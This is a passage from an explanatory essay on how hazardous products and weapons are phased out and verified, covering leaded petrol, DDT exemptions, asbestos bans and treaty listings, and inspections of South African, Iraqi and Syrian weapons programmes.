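By 1988 every refinery had to meet the 0.1-gram limit on its own. The EPA had calculated that a complete ban would be worth its cost, but did not impose one because some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valves. The ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles came in 1996, when hardly any was still sold.

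### What happened to people's blood

The best evidence on blood lead comes from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which sends medical teams around the United States to examine a representative sample of the population. *Chronological trend in blood lead levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest, Pirkle and colleagues, 1983) reports blood tests from nearly 10,000 people aged six months to 74 years. Average blood lead fell by 37% in those four years, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL, and closely followed the amount of lead added to petrol.

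The teams visited different places at different times, so the average could have fallen only because they reached cleaner places later. Annest and colleagues allowed for region, season, income, age, race, sex and how urban each place was, and the fall remained. *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (Pirkle, Brody and colleagues, 1994) compared the same survey with the next one and found that the average had dropped to 2.8 µg/dL by 1988–1991.

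Young children had the most to gain. The average blood lead level for ages one to five fell from 15.2 µg/dL in 1976–1980 to 0.83 in 2011–2016, according to Ruckart, Jones and colleagues (2021) in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*. By 2021–2023 it was 0.53, according to the University of Pennsylvania. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of young children had more than 5 µg/dL in the late 1970s. American health officials now suggest considering follow-up for any child at 3.5 µg/dL or more.

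Other sources of lead shrank too, as food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder and the government banned lead in household paint. An experiment in Italy gives a more direct estimate of petrol's share. For almost two years in the late 1970s, refiners supplied the Turin area with petrol containing lead from a mine at Broken Hill, Australia, which has an unusual mix of isotopes. McGinty (1982) reports in *A Clear Case Against Lead in Petrol* that the change in the isotopes in people's blood afterwards indicated that about 30% of their blood lead came from petrol. This is probably an underestimate, since it would miss lead from older petrol that had settled in soil and dust.

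In *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022), Angrand, Collins and colleagues reviewed studies from six continents and found that blood lead fell in every country that removed lead from petrol. In some cities, though, blood lead did not track the lead content of petrol. In Christchurch, New Zealand, it fell between 1978 and 1984 although petrol had not changed, so something else must have contributed, perhaps better laboratory methods. In Mumbai, the lead in each litre of petrol halved between 1985 and 1995, but people burned about twice as much petrol, and blood lead hardly changed.

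### The last countries

In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to *The Fuels Campaign* by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). That year UNEP began hosting a partnership of governments, oil companies and campaign groups to help these countries stop using it. Many of them had few cars with converters, so the argument that had persuaded GM mattered little there. Some also had old state refineries that needed expensive new equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead. Countries that imported their petrol could switch more easily by ordering a different grade. All of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by 2006.

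The additive's main supplier, a British company called Associated Octel and later renamed Innospec, bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. Chemistry World's *Three jailed over corruption to prolong sales of fuel additives* dates the conspiracies to between 2002 and 2008, the early years of the UN campaign. In Indonesia the company wanted to delay the change to unleaded petrol, and in Iraq it paid to have tests of a rival product sabotaged. Innospec pleaded guilty to the Indonesian bribery in March 2010, and a British court fined it $12.7 million. Four of its former executives were sentenced in 2014, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Four sentenced for role in Innospec corruption* (2014). Dennis Kerrison, a former chief executive, received the longest sentence, four years, which was later cut to three.

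Nobody can say how much longer people breathed lead because of the bribes, since Indonesia also needed to upgrade its refineries. But the company had a clear motive to delay the switch to unleaded petrol because it depended on selling lead additive, whereas GM and the large oil companies could make money from unleaded petrol.

UNEP (2021) announced that filling stations in Algeria, the last country to stop, had used up their remaining stocks that July.

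### Aircraft

Small piston-engined aircraft are the main remaining users of leaded fuel. Their standard fuel, 100LL, may contain up to about 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, nearly as much as average American petrol at its peak in 1973. Many of the engines need very high octane to avoid knocking, which is far more dangerous in the air than on the road. Aircraft also have no catalytic converters for lead to ruin, so the argument for removing it is almost entirely about health. The EPA formally concluded in October 2023 that lead from aircraft endangers the public.

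In 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved G100UL, an unleaded substitute for the leaded aviation fuel 100LL, for virtually all piston-engined aeroplanes. By 2025 only a handful of airports sold it, and some aircraft owners had complained that it damaged paint and seals. An American law of 2024 aims to ensure that pilots are not left without a fuel their engines can use. It requires airports that sold 100LL in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, unless they can offer an unleaded fuel that the FAA has approved for nearly all piston aircraft and that meets an accepted industry standard. In Alaska the requirement lasts until 2032.

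## Why were DDT and asbestos only partly withdrawn?

Leaded aviation fuel is a small remnant of a once-global market, but much more remains of DDT and asbestos. A treaty still lets countries spray DDT indoors against disease-carrying insects. Asbestos has no worldwide ban. About 70 countries prohibit most uses, while others mine and use close to a million tonnes a year.

### DDT after the American ban

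The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects. Armies used it in the Second World War against typhus and malaria, and farmers later used far more of it. DDT breaks down slowly and builds up in fat, so animals at the top of the food chain accumulate the most. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* made this widely known in 1962, and biologists later found that DDT was making the eggshells of birds of prey dangerously thin.

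In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, cancelled nearly all remaining American uses of DDT. He overruled an examiner who had held seven months of hearings and recommended keeping those uses. American use had already fallen from its 1959 peak to about 5,000 tonnes a year, partly because many pests had become resistant. The order exempted public health uses and exports, and an American factory kept making DDT for export for about another decade.

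The Stockholm Convention, which took effect in 2004, covers chemicals that last for years, spread around the world and accumulate in living things. It lists most of them for elimination. During the negotiations, the environmental group WWF called for an end to all DDT use by 2007, but malaria specialists objected, and governments listed DDT for restriction instead, with no end date.

### How the exemption works

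Under Annex B of the Stockholm Convention, countries must stop making and using DDT unless they notify the treaty's secretariat that they intend to continue. The secretariat then adds them to a public register. Listed countries may use DDT only against disease-carrying insects, in line with World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, and only where they have no safe, effective and affordable alternative. They must also report how much they make and use. A group of experts reviews the evidence every two years, and the treaty's members then decide whether any country still needs DDT.

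A country doesn't need anyone's permission to join the register, and its entry never expires. Many countries have used the register to keep DDT available in case they need it. *DDT* (van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 countries have joined and eight have since withdrawn, but only three of the remaining 13 used any DDT in 2023. Botswana's 2004 entry in the register, the Stockholm Convention's *Acceptable Purposes*, says that the country switched to other insecticides in 1998, partly because people complained about stains on their walls, and that it would return to DDT if a mosquito that only DDT could kill invaded. Botswana has since used DDT again, most recently in 2018.

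Governments have discussed an end date for DDT several times but have not set one. Africa Fighting Malaria, which campaigned for DDT, reported that African countries and India rejected any timeline in 2011. At the 2025 conference, many countries, particularly in Africa, said they could not stop using DDT that year, according to IISD's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), a Canadian research institute's record of the talks. The members concluded that malaria control still justified DDT "only in a few specific settings" and agreed to review the question in 2027. The experts met in September 2026 to prepare for that review.

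### Who still makes and uses DDT

The amounts have nevertheless become very small. Van den Berg and several of his co-authors belong to the treaty's expert group, and they give these figures, in tonnes of pure DDT:

| | Peak since 2004 | 2009 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World production | 6,269 (2005) | 3,000–4,000 | 309 |
| World use against disease | 6,170 (2008) | 3,441 | 369 |

India was by far the largest user of DDT until recently, and the only other users in 2023 were South Africa and Zimbabwe. India told the treaty's members that it would stop using DDT in April 2025 but continue to export it. The only known producer is HIL, an Indian state company with one remaining DDT factory, but North Korea may also produce it. A 2009 review, *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control*, reported that North Korea made about 160 tonnes a year, mostly for use in farming,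 a use the treaty forbids.

South Africa and Zimbabwe continue to spray DDT mainly because of cost. Van den Berg and colleagues cite an American programme in 13 African countries that spent $7.69 a year per person protected by spraying houses. The newest insecticides accounted for about $1.96 of that and cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as DDT. With DDT, the programme would have cost between $6.19 and $6.62 per person. Switching from DDT to the new insecticides would therefore raise the total cost by roughly 16% to 24%, a serious increase for South Africa, which pays for all its spraying itself.

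The last buyers of DDT and its last seller also give each other reasons to continue. India has asked how long it should keep the factory open for its African customers, and those customers can postpone switching away from DDT while it is open. Making one large final batch might not solve the problem. Mauritius kept five tonnes for emergencies and is now unsure whether it still works, and Ethiopia has large stocks of old DDT awaiting safe disposal.

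### Did the bans cause malaria deaths?

The American ban on DDT could not have directly caused the millions of malaria deaths that critics of environmental regulation have often blamed on banning the pesticide. It applied only in the United States, which had already eliminated malaria, and it exempted public health uses and exports. Sri Lanka, which critics often cite, had cut malaria to 17 cases in 1963 and stopped spraying soon afterwards because the disease seemed beaten. A major epidemic began there in 1967, five years before the American ban.

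The Stockholm Convention did not cut off supplies either. *Global Trends in the Use of Insecticides to Control Vector-Borne Diseases*, based on data from 125 countries, found that DDT use against disease stayed fairly steady from 2000 to 2009 and that African use rose sharply until 2008. When countries did stop, resistance was often the reason. Ethiopia, for example, changed insecticides in 2009 after its main malaria mosquito became resistant to DDT. Ending farm use probably helped DDT keep working against malaria, because farm spraying exposes far more insects to a chemical than spraying inside houses does.

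The best evidence for the critics comes from South Africa, which replaced DDT with pyrethroids, another class of insecticide, in 1996. A mosquito resistant to pyrethroids, *Anopheles funestus*, then returned, and reported malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back and cases fell steeply, although the worst-affected province also introduced a better drug at about the same time. Environmental concerns had influenced South Africa's decision to give up DDT, but no treaty had required it.

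Disapproval of DDT may have led to deaths elsewhere too. Some aid donors were reluctant to pay for it, and a Ugandan court stopped a spraying programme in 2008 after one season. Nobody has a reliable count of the resulting deaths. The claim is wrong about what the bans prohibited, but South Africa's experience shows that withdrawing DDT without an effective replacement can cause deaths.

DDT also poses health risks. WHO found that exposure in some sprayed areas was above the level of potential concern, particularly for unborn children, breastfed babies and spray workers. The average amount of DDT in human milk has fallen by more than 70% since 2004, according to UN monitoring reported in Down To Earth's *DDT levels have declined in humans, environment since 2004*.

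### Asbestos: banned and still mined

Asbestos is a group of six minerals whose fibres are strong, cheap and fireproof. People who breathe in the fibres may develop lung cancer, lung scarring or mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen), often decades later. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only kind with much commercial use this century.

Iceland introduced the first general ban on asbestos in 1983. The European Union followed in 2005 and Canada, once a leading exporter, in 2018. World consumption has fallen from about 2 million tonnes in 2000 to an estimated 930,000 in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026). Four countries mine nearly all the world's asbestos. In 2025 Russia produced about 310,000 tonnes, China and Kazakhstan 250,000 each, and Brazil 150,000. Most goes into cement roofing, pipes and other building materials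 in Asia. India is the largest importer, and China, Russia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia are also large users.

Brazil is on this list even though its Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional. The country's only producer stopped mining in February 2019, according to USGS's *Asbestos* (2022), but that July the state of Goiás, where the mine is, passed a law allowing the company to produce for export. The Supreme Court upheld its ruling in 2023, and in August 2024 Goiás set a five-year deadline for closing the mine. But the five years begin only when the company and the state agree on a closure plan, which gives the company a reason to negotiate slowly. They had not agreed on a plan by the end of September 2025.

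### Why an American court overturned the 1989 ban

In 1989 the EPA ordered a ban on almost all asbestos products, in stages over about seven years. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban.

The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave enough protection, and the EPA had mainly compared a ban with doing nothing. The judges said it should first have worked out the costs and benefits of milder measures, such as warning labels or workplace exposure limits. They also said it had not properly examined the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free car brakes that might work less well. And they thought some of the bans cost far too much for what they achieved. By the EPA's own estimates, banning asbestos pipe would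 cost $128 million to $227 million and save about three lives. The court let the ban stand only for new uses and for products that companies had already stopped making.

After this defeat, the EPA completed no other ban on an existing chemical under the same provision until Congress rewrote the law in 2016. American asbestos use fell anyway, from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 50 in 2025. Flanagan attributes the decline to health concerns, legal liability and new materials. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit itself had upheld an insulation worker's claim against asbestos manufacturers, and thousands of similar lawsuits followed, making asbestos expensive to sell even where it was legal.

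### The 2024 rule

The remaining American user of raw asbestos is the chlor-alkali industry, which makes chlorine and caustic soda by passing electricity through salt water. Some of its plants use asbestos sheets, called diaphragms, to keep the two products apart. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) counted eight such plants, with about a third of the country's capacity, and estimated that converting them would require $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion of investment.

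The rule banned imports of raw chrysotile at once and gave existing uses different deadlines:

| Use | Last date |
|---|---|
| Car brakes, oilfield brake blocks and some gaskets | November 2024 |
| Chlor-alkali diaphragms | May 2029, or up to 2036 for a company converting several plants |
| Sheet gaskets in most chemical plants | May 2026 |
| Sheet gaskets for the disposal of nuclear material | End of 2037 |

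The rule's benefits look tiny beside these investments. The EPA valued the prevented cancers it could count at only about $6,000 a year, because so few people still work with asbestos. The judges of 1991 would probably have rejected such a rule under the pre-2016 law, but under the new law, the EPA must ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The rule mostly sets a deadline for a change already under way. Its net cost is far below the sum invested, because newer equipment saves energy and the EPA expected most plants to convert eventually anyway.

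Chemical industry associations sued because they thought the EPA's asbestos rule was too strict, while a trade union and several health groups sued because they thought it was too weak. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the cases on 19 November 2026. In *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote that the court could not consider the challengers' arguments because none of them had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) recounts that the EPA had begun to reconsider the rule in 2025 but gave up that July.

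The rule therefore remains in force, but no court has ruled on whether the EPA justified it. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two months earlier the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. Engelhardt called that rule "similar" but declined to discuss what the decision might mean for others.

### How a few countries keep chrysotile off a list

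When members of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, list a chemical, exporters must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it. The treaty does not ban any chemicals. Chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos with a large market, is not on the list, although the other five kinds are.

Listing a chemical requires consensus, so a single member can block it. The members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met all the criteria, but they have not listed it since. Russia and Kazakhstan have been among the regular opponents. Six countries objected in May 2025, according to IISD, and members will consider the listing again in 2027. In 2023 other members tried to create a separate list for blocked chemicals, which would bind only countries that ratified it. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority and narrowly failed. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs,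 by contrast, lets its members tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.

Opponents of listing chrysotile argue that it is safe when handled carefully, and that a listing, though not a ban, would deter buyers. They are probably right about the effect on sales. But WHO holds that all forms of asbestos cause cancer, and careful handling is hard to ensure when builders cut and drill roofing sheets on thousands of small sites.

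### When an exemption shrinks and when it lasts

Exemptions are easy to justify for DDT. Many malarial countries would not have accepted a total ban, and without the exemption the Stockholm Convention might have had to leave DDT out. The exemption let South Africa return to DDT when the replacement failed. Exemptions can also keep countries inside other bans. Several governments rejected the convention's ban on UV-328, a plastic additive, because they had ordered aircraft that contained it. In 2025 the members added an aircraft exemption, which expires by the end of 2030.

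The case against exemptions is that each one gives somebody a reason to ask for another. The Stockholm Convention's scientific committee recommended exempting seven uses of the insecticide chlorpyrifos from a ban, and governments tripled that number when they agreed to the ban in 2025, according to Driliga's *Stockholm Convention parties to phase out toxic pesticide chlorpyrifos* (2025). AgriBusiness Global's *India* (2025) reports that an association of Indian pesticide makers led the opposition to the ban. Companies may also put off looking for a replacement if they expect governments to give them more time.

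DDT and asbestos suggest that exemptions do not last longest where replacements are worst. The use of DDT against disease fell by 94% between 2008 and 2023, even though it is still hard to replace in a few places. Asbestos has substitutes for nearly every use, but consumption has fallen by only about half since 2000.

A better explanation is who makes money from the remaining use. Health ministries buy DDT but earn nothing from it, so they have little reason to defend it once something else works at a price they can afford. Its one known producer is a state company that has begun making mosquito nets and bacterial insecticides instead, with international funding. Asbestos mines, however, support whole towns. Importers paid $480 to $500 a tonne for Russian fibre between 2022 and 2025, according to *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026) by IBAS, which campaigns against asbestos. At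 that price the world's annual output is worth a little under $500 million, small for a world industry but enough to pay for persistent lobbying.

Canada provides a rough test. It helped block the listing of chrysotile for years while still exporting the mineral. Its last mines stopped work in 2011, and in 2012 the government announced it would no longer oppose the listing, although the evidence about the health risks had hardly changed.

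Expiry dates on exemptions seem to matter less than one might expect. The DDT exemption has no expiry date, yet it has shrunk almost to nothing. An exemption for fluorine-based firefighting foams was due to end in June 2026, but the Stockholm Convention's members gave South Korea another four years. A deadline works only if governments are willing to refuse an extension, which they find easier when few people still earn a living from the exempted use.

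## How can inspectors tell that nothing was kept back?

Nobody outside North Korea knows for certain whether it still makes DDT. Such doubt does limited harm with a pesticide but matters much more with weapons, because one hidden bomb could cancel most of the benefit of destroying the others. A government that gives up weapons therefore declares what it has, and inspectors judge whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that it lists everything it should. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of inspectors' recollections from an American government laboratory, traces these two terms to a discussion in the office of Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA in the 1990s.

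It is easier to check that a country's declaration is correct than that it is complete. To check that it is correct, inspectors know where to go and what they should find there, so they can count it, weigh it and take samples. But the declaration is complete only if nothing is hidden anywhere else. Finding a single hidden shell would show that it is incomplete, while finding nothing proves little, since any country has far more buildings than inspectors can enter.

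Inspectors can work out how much nuclear material the country must have produced. If that figure, minus what the country used up, matches what it has declared, nothing should have been kept back. The IAEA tried this in South Africa.

### Fifteen years of records

South Africa signed its inspection agreement in September 1991, ten days after Armscor returned the last of the bomb uranium. The country's first inventory included hundreds of kilograms of HEU. The agreement did not require South Africa to explain what the uranium had been for, and South Africa gave no explanation. The IAEA's September 1992 report did not mention a weapons programme either, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. But the inspectors were suspicious because, as their team leader Demetrius Perricos recalled, there was too much HEU for the country's one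 research reactor. He said he was relieved when de Klerk confessed, because otherwise the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself.

To judge whether the inventory was complete, the team had to know how much HEU the pilot enrichment plant had ever made. Luckily, the plant's staff had kept 15 years of old operating records that they should have thrown away, and the inspectors used these to reconstruct the plant's history with hand calculators.

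The records could have been forgeries. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country but allowed the team to take samples. Laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, dated the samples and all got the same result. The inspector who did most of the reading said he had never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognise the habits of individual operators.

The team also interviewed staff and visited sites, including some that South Africa had not listed. Robert Kelley, the only nuclear weapons engineer on the team, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the government granted every request. He also records that the two sides had agreed that inspectors could not ask how the armed forces would have delivered the bombs or who abroad had supplied the programme, since the answers could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still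 in South Africa.

### The uranium balance

An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which 0.711% is U-235, and splits it into a small amount of product with more U-235 and a large amount of waste with less. Uranium that goes in must come out somewhere, and so must the U-235:

*F* = *P* + *W*

*fF* = *pP* + *wW*

Here *F*, *P* and *W* are the masses of feed, product and waste, and *f*, *p* and *w* are the fractions of U-235 in each. Replacing *W* with *F* − *P* in the second line gives

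*P* = *F*(*f* − *w*)/(*p* − *w*)

So an inspector who knows how much uranium went in, and how much U-235 is left in the waste, can calculate the product without having seen any of it. Suppose a plant used 100 tonnes of natural uranium to make 90% HEU. The feed contained 711 kilograms of U-235, and the answer depends on how much of it stayed in the waste:

| U-235 in the waste | HEU the plant must have made | U-235 in the HEU | U-235 left in the waste |
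|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 458 kg | 412 kg | 299 kg |
| 0.35% | 403 kg | 362 kg | 349 kg |

The difference of 55 kilograms is roughly what one South African bomb reportedly contained. If the operators had run the plant at 0.30% but persuaded the inspectors that it was 0.35%, they could have declared 403 kilograms and kept enough for one bomb. Each error of 0.01 percentage points in the waste figure changes the estimate by about 11 kilograms.

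The waste therefore matters as much as the product, and measuring it was unpleasant work. South Africa had stacked thousands of drums of depleted uranium, old filters and scrap on a hillside, and there were cobras among the drums. Inspectors might have to reach the last drum in the last row to take a proper random sample.

The real balance was also more complicated than this example, because the plant had stopped and restarted and had enriched uranium to several levels. Some uranium had also reacted with materials in the plant and never come out as product. The team's first calculation, in 1992, showed an "apparent discrepancy". After four more visits and a closer look at the shutdowns and chemical losses, the discrepancy was within the normal uncertainty of such records, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), which gave no figure in kilograms.

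The team then checked the answer another way, by estimating from the records how much HEU the plant could have made. It found it "reasonable to conclude" that this was "consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". The check could not rule out a small enough theft, which would also have been consistent with the estimate. Both calculations also relied on the operators' records, which is why dating the ink mattered.

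A second, larger plant, which made uranium for power stations, also had a discrepancy. The inspectors left that until later because the plant was designed for low-enriched uranium. Kelley writes that they finished checking South Africa's first inventory by 1995 but were still analysing some of the waste in 2012. The IAEA first formally concluded in its statement for 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

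### Papers that could also rebuild a bomb

The IAEA routinely accounted for uranium, but confirming that South Africa had destroyed six bombs was outside its usual work, and inspectors had no bombs left to examine. On 17 March 1993, de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's papers. They finished on 23 March, the day before he told parliament about the programme.

Armscor still had the logbooks from building the bombs, brief handwritten lists of the parts it had removed, and some of the parts themselves, mostly damaged. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could make sense of Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault comparing serial numbers. The records of HEU moving between Armscor and the atomic energy agency also matched. But nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device or of the experimental models, or kept track of the natural and depleted uranium used in them,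 which the staff had regarded as ordinary metal.

The IAEA reported that the team had "found no indication to suggest" that any sensitive parts remained in usable form. The evidence for this was weaker than the evidence about the highly enriched uranium, but the uranium mattered more because any leftover bomb parts would be useless without it.

The inspectors then asked South Africa to destroy most of the evidence they had been relying on, because drawings and parts that prove a bomb existed can also help someone build another. They recommended keeping the archive for three months in case of further questions and then destroying it. They counted a part as destroyed only if restoring it would be slower or more expensive than making a new one. They applied a similar rule to two test shafts in the Kalahari desert, which South Africa filled with sand and reinforced concrete. Perricos remembered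 loading the papers onto trucks and burning them in the desert. He admitted that nobody could guarantee there were no copies.

Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. In the late 1990s, the IAEA itself lost its files on the daily work in South Africa, and it shredded those that turned up in 2008.

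### Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969 and had promised to declare all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and found no serious problem, because Iraq was building its weapons programme elsewhere. One undeclared site, a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim, was producing refined uranium ore. Kelley writes that the United States knew this when it bombed the plant in January 1991, but the IAEA did not.

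After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries carrying away huge magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Comparing Iraq's imports with their known uses also helped to expose its biological weapons programme. Inspectors learned that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and that about 17 tonnes were unaccounted for. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had grown biological agents.

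In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons and missiles, hoping to pretend that they had never existed. It let no inspectors watch and kept poor records, so when it later admitted to having had the weapons, it could not prove that it had destroyed them all. It had lied so often that inspectors had little reason to believe it.

The doubt lasted until the American-led invasion of March 2003. Iraq cooperated extensively in the last months before the invasion, and Kelley says the IAEA thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme was left, but the invasion went ahead anyway. Afterwards, American search teams found some old chemical shells and no stockpiles.

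Like Iraq, South Africa destroyed its weapons in secret before any inspector arrived, yet hardly anyone now doubts its account. It had kept the uranium, which inspectors could measure, and its production records, while Iraq had burned or buried much of the equivalent evidence. South Africa also had no history of submitting a false declaration. No powerful government was looking for a reason to disbelieve it, which probably helped as much as the records did.

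### Syria's missing weapons

In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, according to American intelligence. Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reports that Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under American and Russian pressure, to avert air strikes the United States had threatened. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, and the Associated Press (2026) puts the number of declared locations at 26. Foreign ships took the chemicals away in 2014, and an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. OPCW inspectors later confirmed that all the declared chemicals and the 27 facilities were gone.

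Inspectors successfully checked what Syria had declared, but they found gaps in the declaration almost immediately, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a team to pursue them. The team raised 26 issues, many about missing agent or munitions. Syria resolved seven in 12 years. The remaining 19 involve potentially "large quantities" of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

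More direct evidence came from the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, where investigators concluded that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin in the spring of 2017. The many chlorine attacks prove little about a declaration, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that a government may legally own. Sarin has no ordinary industrial use, so these attacks meant that Syria had either kept some back or made more.

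The OPCW could do little about it. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, and Syria did nothing. The following April the other members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to help. The OPCW began visiting sites in March 2025, with a list of more than 100 undeclared places that might have played a part in the programme, but progress was still slow. By March 2026, according to the OPCW, inspectors had visited more than 20 places and found warfare agent in some decaying buried barrels, and the government had handed over some 50,000 pages of documents. But 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army was investigating. The inspectors left the country that month because of threats to their safety.

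They returned in the spring and in May 2026 found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites along the northern coast and in central Syria, and thousands more pages of documents. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* adds that the bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the authorities have arrested 18 people over the programme.

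Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration and destroyed them in August while OPCW inspectors verified the work. It was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The government also declared more production facilities and storage sites, some empty munitions and an ingredient for nerve agent, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, also gave the figure of 42 on 24 November 2026. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, quotes her as adding that inspectors had found more suspicious equipment earlier that month. The day before her speech, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first "chemical missile", according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), from the same agency.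 He may have meant one of the 42 or another weapon, so the verified count remains 42.

Forty-two bombs are a small amount compared with 1,300 tonnes, but they could have killed a great many people. They also do not settle the open questions. If Assad's forces used or dumped some of the missing agent without recording it, nobody may ever be able to account for it, a problem Iraq also created for itself in 1991.

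### What brings hidden weapons to light

Cooperation helps mainly because it makes lying harder. If a government opens its records, staff and buildings to inspectors, any lie has to be consistent with all of them. In South Africa, that would have meant forging thousands of operating logs in many people's styles. But a government can still keep inspectors out of the one building that matters while cooperating everywhere else. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. Kelley writes that Western intelligence agencies had followed its purchases closely but were still surprised to learn that it had obtained drawings for a bomb.

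Defectors can tell inspectors where to look. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. Within days Iraq led inspectors to a chicken farm full of documents, which it claimed he had hidden there. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had already destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, which was broadly true, but the suspicion continued. Another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. He told it to German intelligence, and the United States used it to argue for war in 2003. Defectors often want money, asylum or revenge, so what they say is most useful when it leads to something inspectors can examine for themselves.

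A new government has less reason to protect the old one's secrets. In Syria, about 11 years of questions to Assad's officials had not produced the bombs, which turned up 17 months after he fell. This suggests that a change of government matters a lot, but the search can still be slow because new rulers may not know where everything is, and people who do know may have fled or be afraid of prosecution. Things also disappear in the confusion, as the cylinders near Aleppo did.

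South Africa's government also changed, when the ANC took power in 1994. The ANC had strong reason to expose anything the apartheid government had hidden, but no further bombs or HEU came to light. This is perhaps better evidence that nothing was kept back than the uranium balance, which could not have ruled out a small hidden amount.

Environmental sampling can detect activities that a government has tried to clean up. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, and laboratories test the cloth for particles too small to see. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. One plutonium isotope decays steadily into americium, so the ratio between the two shows how long ago someone purified a sample. The samples from North Korea had several ages, which meant it had separated plutonium more than once.

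Sampling played almost no part in South Africa, where inspectors had records and willing witnesses. It found HEU in an unexpected place only once, at a firing range, and the team traced the particles to a workshop that had handled both HEU and natural uranium. Sampling can show that someone handled a material, but inspectors can learn little from it about how much they had or where it went. It also requires access to the right place, because a sealed shell in a bunker gives off almost nothing. Illegal CFC-11, by contrast, escapes into the air, so scientists were able to detect it from hundreds of kilometres away.

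### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

If Russia and the United States ever dismantled warheads under international inspection, inspectors would have to confirm that each object was a real warhead and not a dummy. But inspectors who examined a warhead in detail would learn how to build one, and most IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons. South Africa avoided this problem by dismantling its bombs before inspectors arrived.

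From 1996 to 2002 the two countries and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Its engineers developed "information barriers", which put a computer between the radiation detector and the inspector. The detector might measure whether an object contains more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium, and the computer would show only a green or red light. The inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged the computer, and the owner has to trust that it does not leak the measurements. According to Kelley, officials thought the risk of a leak was too great. They declared the initiative a success in 2002 and never used it.

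In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that needs no secret computer. The owner secretly loads each detector in a set with a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead would bring them all to the same total. An inspector then fires neutrons through the object at the detectors. If the total is 1,000, and a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector and 450 to another, the owner starts them at 700 and 550. The inspector sees about 1,000 on every detector if the warhead is real, and so learns nothing about its shape, but some of the totals come out wrong if it is a dummy.

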